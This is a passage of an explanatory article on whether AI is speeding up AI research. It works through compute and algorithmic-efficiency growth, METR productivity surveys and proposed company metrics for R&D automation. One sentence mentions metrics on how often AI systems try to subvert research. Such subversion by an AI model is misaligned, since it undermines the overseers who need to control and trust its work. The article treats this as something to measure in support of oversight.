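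However, these inputs are not independent. If better algorithms and more computing power raise the ECI in the same way, the index should rise each year by 6.5 times the sum of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a growth rate of about 1.5. Together with a tripling of efficiency, this implies about 17 points a year, close to the observed 15. Tenfold progress in efficiency would imply 25 points, far above the observed pace. To match that pace with tenfold progress, the slope must be lowered from 6.5 to about 3.9. The threshold is then 12 per cent, which does not change the original conclusion.

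Tenfold progress fits both a slope of 6.5 and a pace of 15 points if training computing power has stopped growing. That is a serious possibility for the recent past, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training computing power. The answer may therefore depend on how much computing power the latest models used, which leading companies rarely publish.

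The slope of 6.5 may be too high, and the threshold therefore too low, if the comparison across years doesn't adjust for date. Newer models use more computing power and also have better algorithms, so an unadjusted comparison can attribute some of the algorithms' effect to computing power. Gundlach and colleagues also found evidence that the gains from algorithms depend on scale, which undermines the assumption that efficiency and computing power are interchangeable.

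### How much AI adds to research effort

The 9 per cent figure is probably less reliable than the threshold. If the 16-point difference is off by three points, the figure becomes about 7 or 11 per cent. The fourfold uplift, which Anthropic considers too high, is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8.

Other surveys give smaller figures. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, rather than its speed. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, AI may take minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the dashboard may not be worth days of work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and METR sees reasons to doubt even these. Over the same 16 points,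 they would imply 2 to 4 per cent per point. The comparison is rough because the respondents worked in many places and with different tools.

Time savings on selected tasks can be much larger than the overall gain in productivity. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that Claude Code made seven of its technical staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for. METR treats this range as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

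Even a correct figure for the rise in people's output overstates the rise in research effort, because effort also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of effort and the other inputs stay fixed, a fourfold rise in output per person raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3 per cent per ECI point.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose uplift went from 1 to 1.4 over the first eight points and from 1.4 to 4 over the next eight. Its average growth would still be 9 per cent per point, but growth in the second half would be 13 per cent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing.

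They also describe a way to estimate this link without asking anyone about productivity. If companies minimise their costs, the effect of one more ECI point equals AI labour's share of research spending times γ, the value of an extra point relative to running more copies of the same model. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so a point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If AI labour accounts for 5 per cent of spending, one point adds 0.8 to 1.5 per cent to effort. For the effect to reach the 15 per cent threshold, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending. The values of γ come from combining two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, so they may not describe today's systems.

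Experiments on single tasks show why better models and more copies need separate measurements. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. This suggests that better models bring large gains on a task with a fixed goal. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People achieved each further 1 per cent speed-up for about $2,500. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but spending more on the same agents stopped helping after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run.

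The calibration also leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and staff. Because the calculation treats purchased computing power as an outside input, it counts this feedback as part of the trend. Cunningham and colleagues include the loop in their full model, but they lack most of the numbers needed to estimate its strength.

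Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's contributors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The data that companies could release

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would most improve the estimate. One item is the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies. Measuring it requires knowing how much computing power was used to train models released since 2024. Another is how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and how each part is growing. They also want direct measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of technical advances, and a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity.

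*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which would supply these figures. Some of the others concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to subvert research. The table covers the metrics most directly relevant to feedback.

| Metric | Expected change as AI does more research | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs, changes in chip prices, waste |
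| Computing power for internal AI work, compared with customer use | Rises | Market conditions, investors' demands |
| Researchers' time | Shifts from writing code to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Eventually falls | Funding, hiring conditions, changes of strategy |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Falls faster | Better data, larger training runs |

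Multiplying the first two metrics gives AI labour's share of research spending, which the γ method needs. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending and a tenth of that computing power runs AI researchers, the share is about 7 per cent. The headcount is harder to interpret, because AI can make human researchers more valuable until it can replace them. A company partway through automating its research might therefore hire more people.

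Chan and colleagues warn that most of their metrics record automation after it has happened. Progress may also be far from proportional to the metrics. AI could do nearly all the work while one human task, such as choosing the direction of research, still limits the pace. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically. Most of the data would also come from the companies, which might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent organisations check the figures or collect some of them directly.
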